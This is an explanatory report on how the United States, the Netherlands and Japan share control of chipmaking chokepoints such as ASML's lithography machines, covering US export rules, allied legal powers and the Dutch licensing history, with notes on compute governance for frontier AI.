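# Technology chokepoints held by allies: how the United States, the Netherlands and Japan share control of chipmaking tools, and what that suggests for governing frontier AI

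## What is a chokepoint, and which ones sit in allied countries?

A technology chokepoint is a step in a supply chain with only one or a few suppliers, whom buyers cannot replace for years. Making advanced computer chips involves several. The best known is a chip-printing machine that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Firms in Japan, Germany, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States control others. Since October 2022, the US government has tried to keep China from making the chips used to train and run the most capable AI models. American firms make only some of the necessary machines, so the US has needed other governments, mostly allies, to restrict the rest.

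The arrangement also matters for governing AI itself. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that computing hardware is easier to govern than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy, because chips are physical, countable and made by a very concentrated industry. If that is right, the states that share control of the chokepoints already have some control over frontier AI (the most capable general models at a given time).

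### Counting suppliers and counting years

The number of suppliers is the easier of the two tests to apply, but it misleads if applied to the wrong market. According to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*, the world spent $136.2 billion on chipmaking tools that year, of which ASML received $27.5 billion, about a fifth. That share alone would not give ASML control of the market. But a factory cannot use an etching machine to do a printing machine's job, so each type of machine is a separate market, and ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced printing machines.

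The other test is how long a buyer would need to find or build a replacement. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, lists the factors besides market share that affect this: the cost of switching, the time a customer takes to qualify a new product, the stocks on hand and the time it takes to build new capacity. By this test, even a cheap chemical can be a chokepoint if the purity standard is strict enough. A monopoly is a weak chokepoint if rivals could copy its product in six months.

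The answer also depends on who is willing to help the buyer. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, published in early 2023 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that China alone would probably need decades to replace the equipment that American firms had stopped selling it. With Dutch or Japanese help, it might need as little as a year or two. These estimates are judgements, but even if both are well off, the gap between them explains why Washington went to its allies.

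### How a chip is printed

Factories build chips in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, the factory deposits a film of material, coats it with a light-sensitive resist, projects a pattern onto the resist, bakes and develops it, and etches away the excess. It may then bombard the wafer with ions to tune the silicon's electrical properties, before stripping off the remaining resist and starting the next layer. The whole process involves hundreds of steps and can take six months.

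Lithography is the projection step. The machine works much like a slide projector in reverse: as ASML's *Lithography principles* describes it, light passes through a blueprint of the pattern, called a mask, and the optics shrink the image onto the wafer. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. A formula called the Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature it can print:

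CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the feature size. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how well the optics gather and focus it, and k₁ is a factor that engineers can lower by tuning the process. To print finer patterns, a toolmaker must shorten the wavelength, increase NA or lower k₁.

Immersion DUV lithography, the older method, uses deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). A thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer raises the aperture to 1.35 on the best machines, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. EUV lithography uses extreme ultraviolet light at 13.5 nm, according to ASML's *Light and lasers*. Its apertures are smaller, at 0.33 on the standard machines and 0.55 on the newest, but its wavelength is so much shorter that λ/NA falls from about 143 nm for immersion to 41 nm for standard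 EUV and 25 nm for the newest machines. At the same k₁, a standard EUV machine therefore prints features about three and a half times finer than the best immersion machine, and the newest prints them almost six times finer.

Producing that light is the hard part. Inside ASML's machine, laser pulses hit tiny droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning them into a plasma that emits EUV light. TRUMPF's *What EUV lithography is* explains that air absorbs this light, so the beam has to travel through a vacuum, where mirrors guide it to the wafer. Sastry and colleagues note that the technology took several decades and billions of dollars to develop.

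An immersion machine can print features below its normal size limit if the factory exposes the same layer several times through different masks. Each extra exposure adds steps and chances for error, which lowers the yield of working chips. EUV can often print the same layer in one exposure. The two methods therefore differ largely in cost and yield, and Sastry and colleagues mention an argument that chipmakers could produce high-end chips without EUV at a significant loss of efficiency. A ban on EUV sales alone would leave that expensive route open. In 2021 a US government commission on AI and national security, quoted by CSIS, therefore recommended that the three countries restrict both EUV and immersion machines.

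Chipmakers need these machines for AI chips because the chips pack very many transistors into a small area and need a lot of fast memory alongside the processor. Makers of the most complex chips have to use the latest EUV systems, according to ASML. DUV machines still print most layers in the world's chips, including layers in chips that also require EUV, so a factory for AI chips needs both.

Chipmakers name each generation of chips by a size in nanometres. These names no longer match any physical dimension, but a smaller number still means a more advanced chip, so a "7 nm" chip is more advanced than a "16 nm" one. The US rules of October 2022 counted logic chips (processors) as advanced at 16 nm or below, and set separate thresholds for the two main kinds of memory.

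### Who holds what

Among chipmaking tools, lithography machines have the most geographically concentrated production. Dutch and Japanese firms together made more than 99% of the world's main lithography machines in 2019, according to CSIS. That figure is old, but in its report for 2025 ASML still names Canon and Nikon of Japan as its main competitors in DUV. It also mentions unnamed newcomers, some driven by their countries' ambition to be self-sufficient. Chipmakers that need immersion machines can, in practice, choose only between ASML and Nikon.

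Japan's other, less noticed strength is in the machines that coat wafers with resist and develop the pattern afterwards, which Tokyo Electron sells. CSIS calls Japan dominant in these tools but gives no number. *Semiconductor Equipment*, an unsigned online guide from The Machine Behind AI, puts the company's share at 91%, a figure to use with some caution. Japanese firms are also leading suppliers of silicon wafers and photoresists.

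American toolmakers lead in other steps, namely depositing films, etching them and inspecting the result. The October 2022 rules listed 11 types of advanced equipment that, according to CSIS, had no foreign substitute. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are the three largest American toolmakers, and with ASML and Tokyo Electron they are the five largest in the world. Yole Group's *Status of the Wafer Fab Equipment Industry 2026* lists the same five leaders and puts the 2025 market at $129 billion.

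| Country | Firms | What they supply | Position | According to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML | EUV and DUV lithography machines | Only maker of EUV machines | ASML |
| Japan | Nikon, Canon | DUV lithography machines | ASML's main rivals in DUV | ASML |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron | Tools for several steps, including resist coating | Among the five largest toolmakers | TechInsights |
| Germany | Zeiss SMT | Lenses and mirrors for ASML | Sole supplier | ASML |
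| Germany | Trumpf | Lasers for the EUV light source | Supplier to ASML | TRUMPF |
| South Korea | SK hynix, Samsung | High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | Two of three major makers; the third is Micron of the US | Marciniak |
| Taiwan | TSMC | Manufacture of processors that other firms design | Leading contract chipmaker | Marciniak |
| United States | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA | Deposition, etching, inspection and process control | Among the five largest toolmakers | TechInsights |

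The Taiwanese and Korean firms hold a different kind of chokepoint from the toolmakers, whose machines they buy. They supply finished AI chips and the memory that goes with them. (Taiwan is a close partner of the United States rather than a treaty ally.) TSMC had about 90% of contract manufacturing at 10 nm and below in 2020, according to Sastry and colleagues. TSMC also depends on advanced chips. Marciniak reports that those at 7 nm and below brought in 74% of its wafer revenue in 2025, though this share doesn't measure how much the world depends on TSMC.

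### Chokepoints inside chokepoints

ASML's monopoly depends on suppliers that are monopolies themselves. Carl Zeiss SMT, the chip-equipment arm of the German optics company, supplies its lenses and mirrors under an exclusive arrangement. ASML tells investors that Zeiss's capacity limits the number of machines ASML can build, and that a prolonged failure at Zeiss would effectively put ASML out of business. In 2025, ASML bought €4.41 billion of goods from Zeiss SMT and its subsidiaries, and at the end of the year it had €1.91 billion in outstanding loans to the firm.

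Only two sites in the world, both in Germany, can build these optical systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*. In July 2026 Zeiss was moving staff into the first new building at one of them, four years after breaking ground. Zeiss already knows how to make the mirrors, and it has a guaranteed customer that lends it money. A newcomer would have to learn the craft as well as put up the building, so replacing Zeiss would probably take longer than four years.

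ASML's light sources come partly from California. In 2013, ASML bought Cymer, a San Diego maker of light sources, to speed up the development of EUV. ASML's *Cymer* says the business now makes the sources for DUV machines, while ASML's *San Diego at a glance* describes research and manufacturing in the city for both DUV and EUV sources. The laser that strikes the tin comes from Trumpf, another German firm. TRUMPF (2025) describes its partnership with ASML as close and exclusive, and its newest EUV laser has more than 450,000 parts and weighs over 20 tons. China is also part of the supply chain, because ASML's machines contain magnets that depend on rare earths, and China has imposed export controls on some of them.

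No country is self-sufficient in chipmaking. The United States designs the leading AI chips but relies on Asian factories to make them, and those factories use imported machines with parts from several countries. Marciniak calls this "asymmetric interdependence". ASML's reliance on American suppliers also gives the US government some legal authority over the Dutch company's machines.

The only maker of a part can halt production of the whole machine by refusing to supply it. If Zeiss stopped delivering mirrors, ASML could not build EUV machines for anyone, whatever the Dutch government wanted. When several countries make a product, or could learn to, all of them have to refuse, because buyers can turn to any country that still sells it.

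### What Washington wants from its allies

The United States has asked its allies to withhold what only they can make, above all advanced lithography machines. The Dutch government can withhold EUV machines on its own, but withholding immersion machines also requires Japan, because Nikon could otherwise supply the customers that ASML had to turn away.

The United States also wants its allies not to backfill, which means selling a buyer products that another country's firms are no longer allowed to sell it. CSIS describes the risk as it looked in 2022. Dutch and Japanese firms had mostly stayed out of the American specialities, because catching up would have cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, for a small and unprofitable share of the market. Once Washington barred American firms from selling advanced tools to China, a Dutch or Japanese firm could have had the Chinese market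 to itself, used the income to fund a new product line, and then competed with the Americans everywhere else. American firms would have lost sales and faced new competitors, and China would still have obtained the tools.

According to CSIS's sources, the understanding that the three governments reached in January 2023 covered both requests. An ally loses existing sales when it withholds its own machines, and possible new sales when it agrees not to replace machines that other suppliers withhold. Neither promise binds Chinese toolmakers, which TechInsights reports have benefited as foreign suppliers pulled back.

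Governments carry out both policies mainly through export licences. An export licence is a government's permission to ship a particular item to a particular buyer or country, and the seller of a controlled item needs one before shipping it. How officials judge applications matters as much as which items are controlled. They may weigh each sale on its merits, known as case-by-case review, or apply a presumption of denial, which means refusing unless they see a strong reason to agree. In practice, a presumption of denial comes close to a ban.

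The October 2022 US rules show how precisely a government can target export controls. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, faced a presumption of denial on all the American tools it wanted for its 14 nm factories, but for its 28 nm factories it could still buy American machines that can make both older and newer chips.

Delegation means that the United States leaves the licensing of a product to an allied government when both could claim authority over it, usually on condition that the ally's controls are equivalent to its own. For an ASML machine, Dutch officials would make the decision instead of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Outsiders may find equivalence hard to check. The Dutch government publishes its list of controlled machines, but as CSIS points out, it could move from case-by-case review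 to a presumption of denial, or presumably back again, without announcing it.

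## How can Washington control a machine built in another country?

The United States can delegate a decision only if it has some claim to make it. Its claim over a machine built in the Netherlands comes from the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS writes under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Most countries license goods as they leave their own territory, but the American regulations also cover some goods that have never been in the United States, because they contain American parts or were made with American technology. Lawyers call it extraterritorial control when one country regulates what firms do in another.

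An exporter has to check whether the regulations apply to an item, and then whether the sale needs a licence. Many items under the regulations can go to most buyers without one. For foreign-made goods, the de minimis threshold and the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) determine whether the regulations apply. Product lists, the Entity List and end-use rules determine whether the sale needs a licence. The US Persons Rule is separate because it restricts what Americans do, even with goods that the regulations don't cover.

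### Products, buyers and uses

The main product list is the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code and a technical description. The code and the destination together determine whether a seller needs a licence. According to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), BIS created four entries in October 2022 for high-performance chips, chipmaking tools and related software. No international body had agreed to them.

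The Entity List covers people, companies, facilities and government institutions that BIS considers a threat to American security or foreign policy. A seller may need a licence to supply them with items that other Chinese customers can buy freely. A listed company can try to avoid these restrictions by buying through a subsidiary. To prevent this, BIS issued a rule in September 2025 that automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed ones (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). BIS suspended the rule that November, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

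End-use rules depend on what the buyer will do with an item. Since October 2022, a seller who knows, or has reason to know, that an item will help make advanced chips in China has needed a licence, even for some goods that are otherwise uncontrolled. The scope of this requirement depends on the definition of "advanced". The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of 2 December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, keeps the existing 16 nm threshold for logic chips and counts NAND, the memory used for storage, as advanced at 128 layers or more.

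BIS had more trouble defining which DRAM, the working memory next to a processor, counts as advanced. The earlier definition used the spacing of features on the chip, so factories could stack cells to fit in far more memory without meeting it. BIS therefore switched to the area of a memory cell (below 0.0019 square micrometres) or the density of the memory (above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre). According to Allen and Goldston, BIS changed the definition of advanced chips again in January 2025.

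If a bridge or tunnel joins an older factory to one that makes advanced chips, the seller has to treat the two buildings as a single site unless BIS has advised otherwise.

### What Americans may do

The US Persons Rule traditionally barred American citizens and companies from supporting the development of weapons of mass destruction, even when no American goods were involved. In October 2022, BIS told them that supporting advanced chip production in China also required a licence, because it "could involve" support for such weapons. Allen and Goldston call this a novel judgement, and America's allies haven't adopted it.

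In its December 2024 rule, BIS updated the list of foreign tools to which the restriction applies regardless of end use or end user. An American engineer working for a Chinese chipmaker would need a licence to service one of these tools, even if it contained no American parts. The United States can therefore restrict some of the expertise that keeps a machine running even when it has no jurisdiction over the machine itself.

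### A $50 million machine

An invented example shows how the rules on foreign-made goods work. A Dutch firm wants to sell a $50 million lithography machine to a factory in China. The machine contains $6 million of controlled American content, meaning parts that would themselves need a licence to go to China.

The de minimis calculation divides the controlled American content by the value of the finished machine:

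$6 million / $50 million = 12%

The usual threshold for China is 25% controlled American content by value, or $12.5 million for this machine. At 12%, the machine is below the threshold, so the regulations don't cover it. If BIS set the threshold at zero, any controlled American content would bring the machine under the regulations.

The zero threshold that BIS adopted for advanced tools in December 2024 is slightly narrower than that, because it applies only if the machine contains a chip of American origin. The machine is covered if the $6 million includes one such chip, but if the money was all spent on valves and pumps, the 25% threshold still applies and the machine is not covered.

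Suppose the Dutch firm then redesigns the machine and removes every American part. The de minimis calculation now gives zero, but the FDPR can still apply, because it depends on how people made the machine or its components. There are three ways in:

1. The machine is itself the direct product of certain American technology or software, such as controlled American design data.
2. The machine came from a factory that is the direct product of American technology, or that uses a major piece of equipment which is.
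3. The machine contains something, such as a chip, that came from a factory like that.

Our redesigned machine has a circuit board with one chip from Taiwan, which the Taiwanese factory etched with an American tool. That is enough to bring the whole $50 million machine under American regulations, even if the chip cost only a few dollars.

BIS presumes that any chip has passed through at least one American tool, and American firms do lead in deposition, etching and inspection. If a tool of the relevant type contains even one chip, the exporter must resolve a "red flag" before shipping, which in practice means showing that the chip was made without American tools. Allen and Goldston conclude that effectively all chips now count as American in origin. Strictly, the rule distinguishes chips of American origin, which matter for the de minimis threshold, from chips made with American tools, which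 matter for the FDPR. For a toolmaker, though, the result is much as they describe, since a modern lithography machine almost certainly contains chips.

Even when the regulations cover the machine, the Dutch firm may not need a licence. That depends on the type of machine, the customer and, since December 2024, the country the firm exports from.

### What BIS changed in December 2024

The October 2022 rules had already created one new version of the FDPR for advanced computing chips and another for items going to supercomputers, and widened an existing version for certain companies on the Entity List. Chinese buyers had been getting controlled American tools and spare parts through partners in other countries, and Allen and Goldston describe the wider FDPR as an answer to that loophole. Tools that foreign firms had built themselves were a bigger gap. BIS added more tools to its list in October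 2023, but by late 2024 it had found that Chinese firms of concern were still buying tools made abroad with American technology. BIS argued that the United States should restrict these tools as it already restricted American ones.

So on 2 December 2024 it issued two new versions of the FDPR for chipmaking tools.

The first depends on the destination. It covers the most advanced types of tool when the exporter knows they are going to Macau or to a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

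The second rule depends on the buyer. BIS added a "Footnote 5" mark to certain Entity List companies that it linked to advanced chip production. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) counts 140 additions to the list that day, nine of which received the new restrictions, along with seven entries that BIS modified. For these 16 entries, the rule covers specially designed parts and a much longer list of tools, including some that the United States otherwise controls only lightly. It applies if a marked company has any role in the deal, or if the item will go into equipment that the company makes, buys or orders. Buying through a trading company therefore doesn't avoid the rule if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, who the real customer is.

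BIS can also approve some of these sales. Unless a company's entry provides otherwise, officials review an application case by case when another foreign-made product does the same job and needs no American licence, so BIS's licensing policy takes account of backfilling.

Two further provisions concern machines that a customer already has. Some equipment needs a software key to run, and BIS now treats the key like the machine it unlocks. If BIS imposes a licence requirement after delivery, the supplier needs a licence to provide the next key. BIS also warned exporters that if a machine would have needed a licence from BIS or another government, and they doubt that anyone obtained it, they must resolve the doubt before servicing or upgrading the machine. The warning gives Dutch and Japanese licence requirements some backing in American law.

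The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has kept revising its controls. In January 2025 it amended and clarified the December rule. Its newest controls, issued on 16 November 2026, extend to remote access to computing power through certain foreign data centres, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

### The 33 exempt countries

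Under the December 2024 rule, the United States claims authority over nearly every advanced chipmaking tool in the world but exempts tools from 33 countries. These are Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and 25 of the 27 members of the European Union, including the Netherlands and Germany. An exporter in one of these countries needs no American licence under the destination-based rule, as long as neither the exporter nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country. The buyer-based rule generally exempts the same 33 countries.

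Under these rules, our $50 million machine can leave the Netherlands without an American licence, and the Dutch government decides whether to allow the export. The exemption for listed countries depends on where the exporter is, so it would not apply if the same Dutch group shipped the machine to China from a subsidiary in Singapore. It also would not apply to a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands.

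BIS explained that it included the 33 countries because their governments belong to multilateral export control bodies and "have the authority to control key SME items of concern" (SME stands for semiconductor manufacturing equipment, or chipmaking tools). The rule doesn't require them to use that authority or to adopt controls equivalent to America's.

Equivalence does matter for exporters in unlisted countries, who are exempt from the destination-based rule if their country "has implemented equivalent controls". Under BIS's strict definition, the tool must be on the country's own control list, and the country must apply the same licence review policy as the United States. An exporter who isn't sure can ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

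It isn't clear that the Netherlands and Japan would pass this test, but neither has to, because both are on the list. Allen and Goldston quote a Dutch minister who said in April 2023 that her government judged applications case by case, and they cite a Reuters report from that July that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial.

It also leaves them dependent on American goodwill. The FDPR still covers their tools, so BIS could restore the licence requirement just by deleting a country's name from the list. It could do so quickly. The December 2024 rule took effect the day BIS announced it, and the public could comment only afterwards, although toolmakers had until the end of the month to comply with the main provisions. So far BIS has not changed the list. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024), a copy of the regulation from May 2026, contains the same 33 names.

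The rule also keeps an older clause that is closer to an explicit bargain. For one class of lithography machine, the de minimis threshold falls to zero if the machine will help make advanced logic chips, unless the exporting country has put such machines on its own control list. BIS noted in a footnote that Japan had listed immersion lithography equipment on 23 July 2023. The ally has to list the machines to qualify for this exception, but it still decides how strictly to handle export applications.

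South Korea is the most important country missing from the list. It is a treaty ally, makes chipmaking tools and belongs to the same multilateral bodies as the countries that BIS exempted, so BIS's stated reason can't fully explain the omission. Allen and Goldston take it as a sign that Washington will restrict firms in countries that haven't aligned with it but may exempt those countries if they adopt equivalent controls, which would make the list partly an inducement. Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia, Israel and India are also missing, as are Turkey, a NATO member, and Cyprus and Malta, the only EU states left off.

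South Korea is treated more leniently than some of the others. When its firms sell to the 16 marked entries, they need an American licence for only one class of tools, and only if South Korea lacks equivalent controls on that class. Firms based in Malaysia need one for the whole range. But the December rule also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which affected South Korea because the 33-country exemption covers only tools. The restriction applies above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, a threshold that BIS said every high-bandwidth memory product then in production exceeded. Applications to supply Chinese companies face a presumption of denial.

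### What the allies' own laws allow

Leaving the decision to an ally is useful only if the ally can lawfully refuse a licence. The EU's main export control law, Regulation 2021/821, requires a licence to export any product on a common list, which combines the lists of four international bodies. National governments handle the applications, and Allen and Goldston point out that a government could approve every one it received. The EU can't compel its members to adopt American-style controls on chips or the tools that make them.

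Article 9 of the regulation allows a member government, acting on its own, to ban the export of an unlisted product or require a licence for it, for reasons of public security or human rights. The Dutch government cited Article 9 when it added licence requirements for more chipmaking tools in June 2023. Spain, France, Germany and Italy have also adopted their own controls.

The limits of Article 9 affect what Washington can ask. Public security is a broad reason for a ban, and it fits machines that could help a foreign military. It fits less well if the ban is mainly meant to keep a Dutch firm from taking business that an American firm has lost.

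Dutch controls also don't name China. The same minister described the policy as "country-neutral", but officials consider the destination and the end user when they judge an application, so they can approve a machine for Taiwan and refuse the same machine for China.

Japan, like the Netherlands, relied on powers it already had. In 2023 the government used the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which dates from 1949, to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking tool.

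Beyond product lists, the allies have much less to work with. The table is drawn from Allen and Goldston's comparison.

| Can the government restrict... | United States | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| products that no international body has listed? | Yes | Yes, under Article 9 | Yes, under the 1949 Act | Yes |
| named buyers? | Yes, through the Entity List | Only through EU sanctions | Yes, over weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Yes, but more narrowly than the US |
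| unlisted goods that help make advanced chips? | Yes | No | No | No |
| its citizens' help with advanced chipmaking abroad? | Yes, through the US Persons Rule | No | No | Partly, through a law on industrial technology |
| goods made in other countries? | Yes, through de minimis and the FDPR | No real equivalent | No real equivalent | No real equivalent |

The second row is a particular problem for the Netherlands because it would need EU sanctions to blacklist a Chinese chipmaker, and every member state must agree to those.

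The last row can matter just as much, as Japan found in a dispute with South Korea. In July 2019 Japan began to require individual licences to export hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and related chemicals to South Korea. Allen and Goldston cite a World Bank analysis which found that Japanese firms moved production of these chemicals to subsidiaries in South Korea. This was legal, because Japan's controls applied only to goods leaving Japan. An equivalent of the FDPR would have let Japan control the chemicals made in South Korea too. The Dutch government has less to fear, because production of lithography machines would be far harder to move than production of a chemical, but makers of simpler tools or parts might be able to move theirs.

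### Wassenaar and the argument over allied powers

Of the four international bodies behind the EU's list, the Wassenaar Arrangement matters most for chipmaking tools. Its members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses), and each government applies the lists through its own laws and licences. Every member, including Russia, must consent to adding a product. Members can usually add products only once a year, and according to Allen and Goldston, an addition can take up to three years even when things go well. The founding document also rules out measures "directed against any state or group of states", so Wassenaar cannot adopt a control aimed at China.

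Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, getting agreement has become even harder. Allen and Goldston quote the European Commission accusing Russia of blocking important controls on emerging technologies. Like-minded governments have responded by informally adding the same products to their national lists without waiting for Russia to agree, a practice known as "Wassenaar minus one". The United States took part in September 2024, when BIS added chipmaking equipment and other items to its own list under a rule whose title describes the controls as consistent with those of "international partners".

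American involvement seems to have shrunk since then. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* (Benson and Linafelter, 2026) reports that BIS has restricted travel to Wassenaar, sharply cut staff contact with foreign governments, and lost experienced negotiators. These changes would weaken the informal route too, since parallel lists depend on officials comparing technical details.

Allen and Goldston describe the Dutch and Japanese governments imposing their own controls on products outside the Wassenaar lists. Benson and Linafelter, writing for the same think tank a year later, say that neither government can do this, a claim that would undermine most of the cooperation in this area if it were right.

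The law supports Allen and Goldston. A Wassenaar list is a minimum that members agree to control, and governments are free to add to it. Article 9 exists for products that the EU's common list leaves out, and that list already includes everything on Wassenaar's. The Dutch government invoked Article 9 for chipmaking tools in 2023. Japan did the equivalent under its 1949 Act, and BIS's footnote on immersion lithography confirms the listing from the American side.

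Benson and Linafelter are more convincing when they warn that closer alignment would take a lot of legislative work. The Netherlands and Japan could add products to their control lists under existing powers, but they would probably need new ones to copy the Entity List or the US Persons Rule, because neither country's export law now allows controls that broad. The MATCH Act, which would press allies to align with American controls on chipmaking tools, could run into this limit. But Allen and Goldston's main conclusion is that a lack of legal authority can't fully explain why allies have done less than Washington wanted. The Dutch and Japanese governments had the authority to restrict tools well before they used it.

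## How did the Netherlands come to restrict ASML's sales?

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML permission to sell a $150 million EUV machine to China. The buyer, according to press reports, was SMIC. ASML never shipped the machine.

ASML needed the licence because the Wassenaar list already covered any lithography machine whose light has a wavelength below 193 nm, which includes EUV machines. So the decision belonged to the Dutch government, and American officials spent months looking for a way around that. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, the Commerce Department audited the machine to see whether it exceeded the 25% de minimis threshold. One source told Reuters that it did not.

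The United States therefore had to persuade the Dutch government. American and Dutch defence officials met at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo visited the Netherlands in June 2019 and urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, American officials gave him a classified intelligence report on the possible consequences of China acquiring ASML's technology.

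By then the licence had already expired, unused, on 30 June. Dutch officials normally consider a renewal in the eight weeks after expiry, but they did not grant one in that time. The government did not change the law or announce a refusal. In January 2020 ASML was still waiting for an answer to a new application, and a foreign ministry spokeswoman said only that such licences were at the government's sovereign discretion. The American ambassador, however, confirmed that Washington wanted to discourage exports of chip technology to China, as DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020) reported.

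The Dutch government withheld the licence under pressure from the United States. Some later accounts, including Fortune's *US widens chip controls leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024), credit American rules with stopping EUV sales in 2019, but those rules didn't cover the machine if Reuters' source was right about the audit.

### An understanding without a text

On 18 December 2020 the Dutch cabinet adopted a framework for judging exports of chip technology, and told parliament about it in confidence. Two years later Liesje Schreinemacher, then minister for foreign trade, described it publicly in a letter published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, as *Wapenexportbeleid* ("Arms export policy", 2022). Officials were to weigh three aims: preventing Dutch goods from being put to unwanted uses, such as in weapons; avoiding unwanted strategic dependencies;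 and preserving Dutch technological leadership and Western standards.

The framework came almost two years before the American rules of October 2022, which is some evidence that the Dutch had reasons of their own. But it came after the EUV campaign, so we can't tell from it what they would have done if left alone.

In her letter, Schreinemacher called the October rules unilateral and noted that they affected Dutch companies indirectly, through American subsidiaries and staff. Her government was asking Washington for clarity and for talks about unforeseen effects on competition. Eleven days later, the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* reported an agreement on limiting chip exports to China. When MPs asked about it, the minister referred them to her letter and to a confidential briefing (Tweede Kamer, 2022).

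The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding in late January 2023 but published no text. Some officials told CSIS that "deal" was too strong a word because details remained open. CSIS thought the secrecy was probably meant to make Chinese retaliation less likely. Outsiders had to guess the terms from the law and the market.

CSIS correctly expected the Dutch to set the threshold for controls at immersion lithography. It expected them to rely on Article 4 of the EU regulation, which concerns weapons of mass destruction, but they used the broader Article 9. It also expected them to treat Chinese-owned factories in China differently from foreign-owned ones, as Washington does, but the published Dutch rules make no such distinction. A law firm writing on JD Supra expected the Dutch government to issue no licences to export the targeted machines to China, but the government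 issued some within a year.

### The letter and the regulation

On 8 March 2023 Schreinemacher told parliament that the government would require licences for "the most advanced" immersion machines and for some deposition tools (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023). She would have preferred to act through Wassenaar and promised to submit proposals there, but she saw little chance of consensus because Russia could block it. In the meantime, the Netherlands would set up a national list by ministerial regulation. This needed no vote in parliament, although ASML had believed that new legislation would be necessary.

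The letter says talks with "international partners" also showed that extra controls were necessary, but it doesn't mention the January understanding or name China. When Eppink, a JA21 MP, asked why it didn't name China, Schreinemacher replied that Dutch policy was country-neutral (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Eppink (JA21)*, 2023). He also asked whether a clear dividing line would be better than judging each case, and she answered that two sales to the same country can carry different risks. She denied that each licence would be subject to international bargaining and said officials would judge every application on its merits, "in a national context".

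Schreinemacher signed the regulation on 23 June 2023. The government gazette, the Staatscourant, published it on 30 June as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), and it took effect on 1 September. Its central article forbids anyone to export the listed equipment from the Netherlands without a licence from the minister. The rule covers only exports out of the EU, so a shipment to Germany needs no licence. The exporter applies to Customs and has to name the final destination and the end user. The minister can attach conditions to a licence, and can later revoke it if the exporter gave false information or broke the conditions, or for reasons of foreign and security policy.

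The list included certain deposition tools and EUV pellicles, the thin membranes that protect a mask from dust. It defined the covered lithography machines by two technical tests, not by model name.

The first test is the smallest feature a machine can print, calculated with the Rayleigh formula and a fixed k₁ of 0.25. For the best immersion machines this gives:

0.25 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 36 nm

The Dutch regulation covers immersion machines because their resolution falls within its 45 nm limit. It doesn't cover dry machines that use the same light, because without water their numerical aperture can't exceed 1 and they can't get below about 48 nm. The Wassenaar list has the same 45 nm limit, yet CSIS found that only EUV machines met it, so the international formula must assume a higher k₁, one of the factors used to calculate resolution. Dutch officials could include immersion machines by lowering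 k₁ without changing the 45 nm limit.

The second test is overlay, or how accurately the machine lines up a new pattern with one already printed on the wafer. Overlay matters most when a factory exposes the same layer several times to get finer features, because the exposures have to fit together. The regulation covered machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less. This included ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion models, but not the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

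The explanatory note justifies the restrictions on grounds of public security, because advanced chips can make a crucial contribution to weapons and the Netherlands holds an exceptional position in the supply chain. It also refers to "other, significant implications" for the long-term security of the Netherlands and its allies, without specifying them. The note omits technological leadership, which was one of the three aims in the March letter. An openly economic aim would have been hard to defend under Article 9, but officials could still consider technological leadership when they judged an application.

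The government expected 24 licence applications at first and about 20 a year after that. These numbers are small, but a single licence can cover several shipments.

### Licences granted and withdrawn

The first public test of the new system came within months, when *Het Financieele Dagblad* reported on 3 January 2024 that the government had revoked export licences for ASML machines bound for China. An MP asked whether the report was true, what had changed since the government granted the licences, and whether the Americans had requested the revocation.

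Geoffrey van Leeuwen, who had succeeded Schreinemacher, answered on 5 February in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Zeedijk (Nieuw Sociaal Contract)* (2024). He would not discuss individual licences or conversations with allies, but wrote that, in general, an assessment could lead the government to allow an export, refuse it, or revise an earlier decision. He also disclosed that the government had granted "a few" licences since September to export advanced chipmaking equipment to China.

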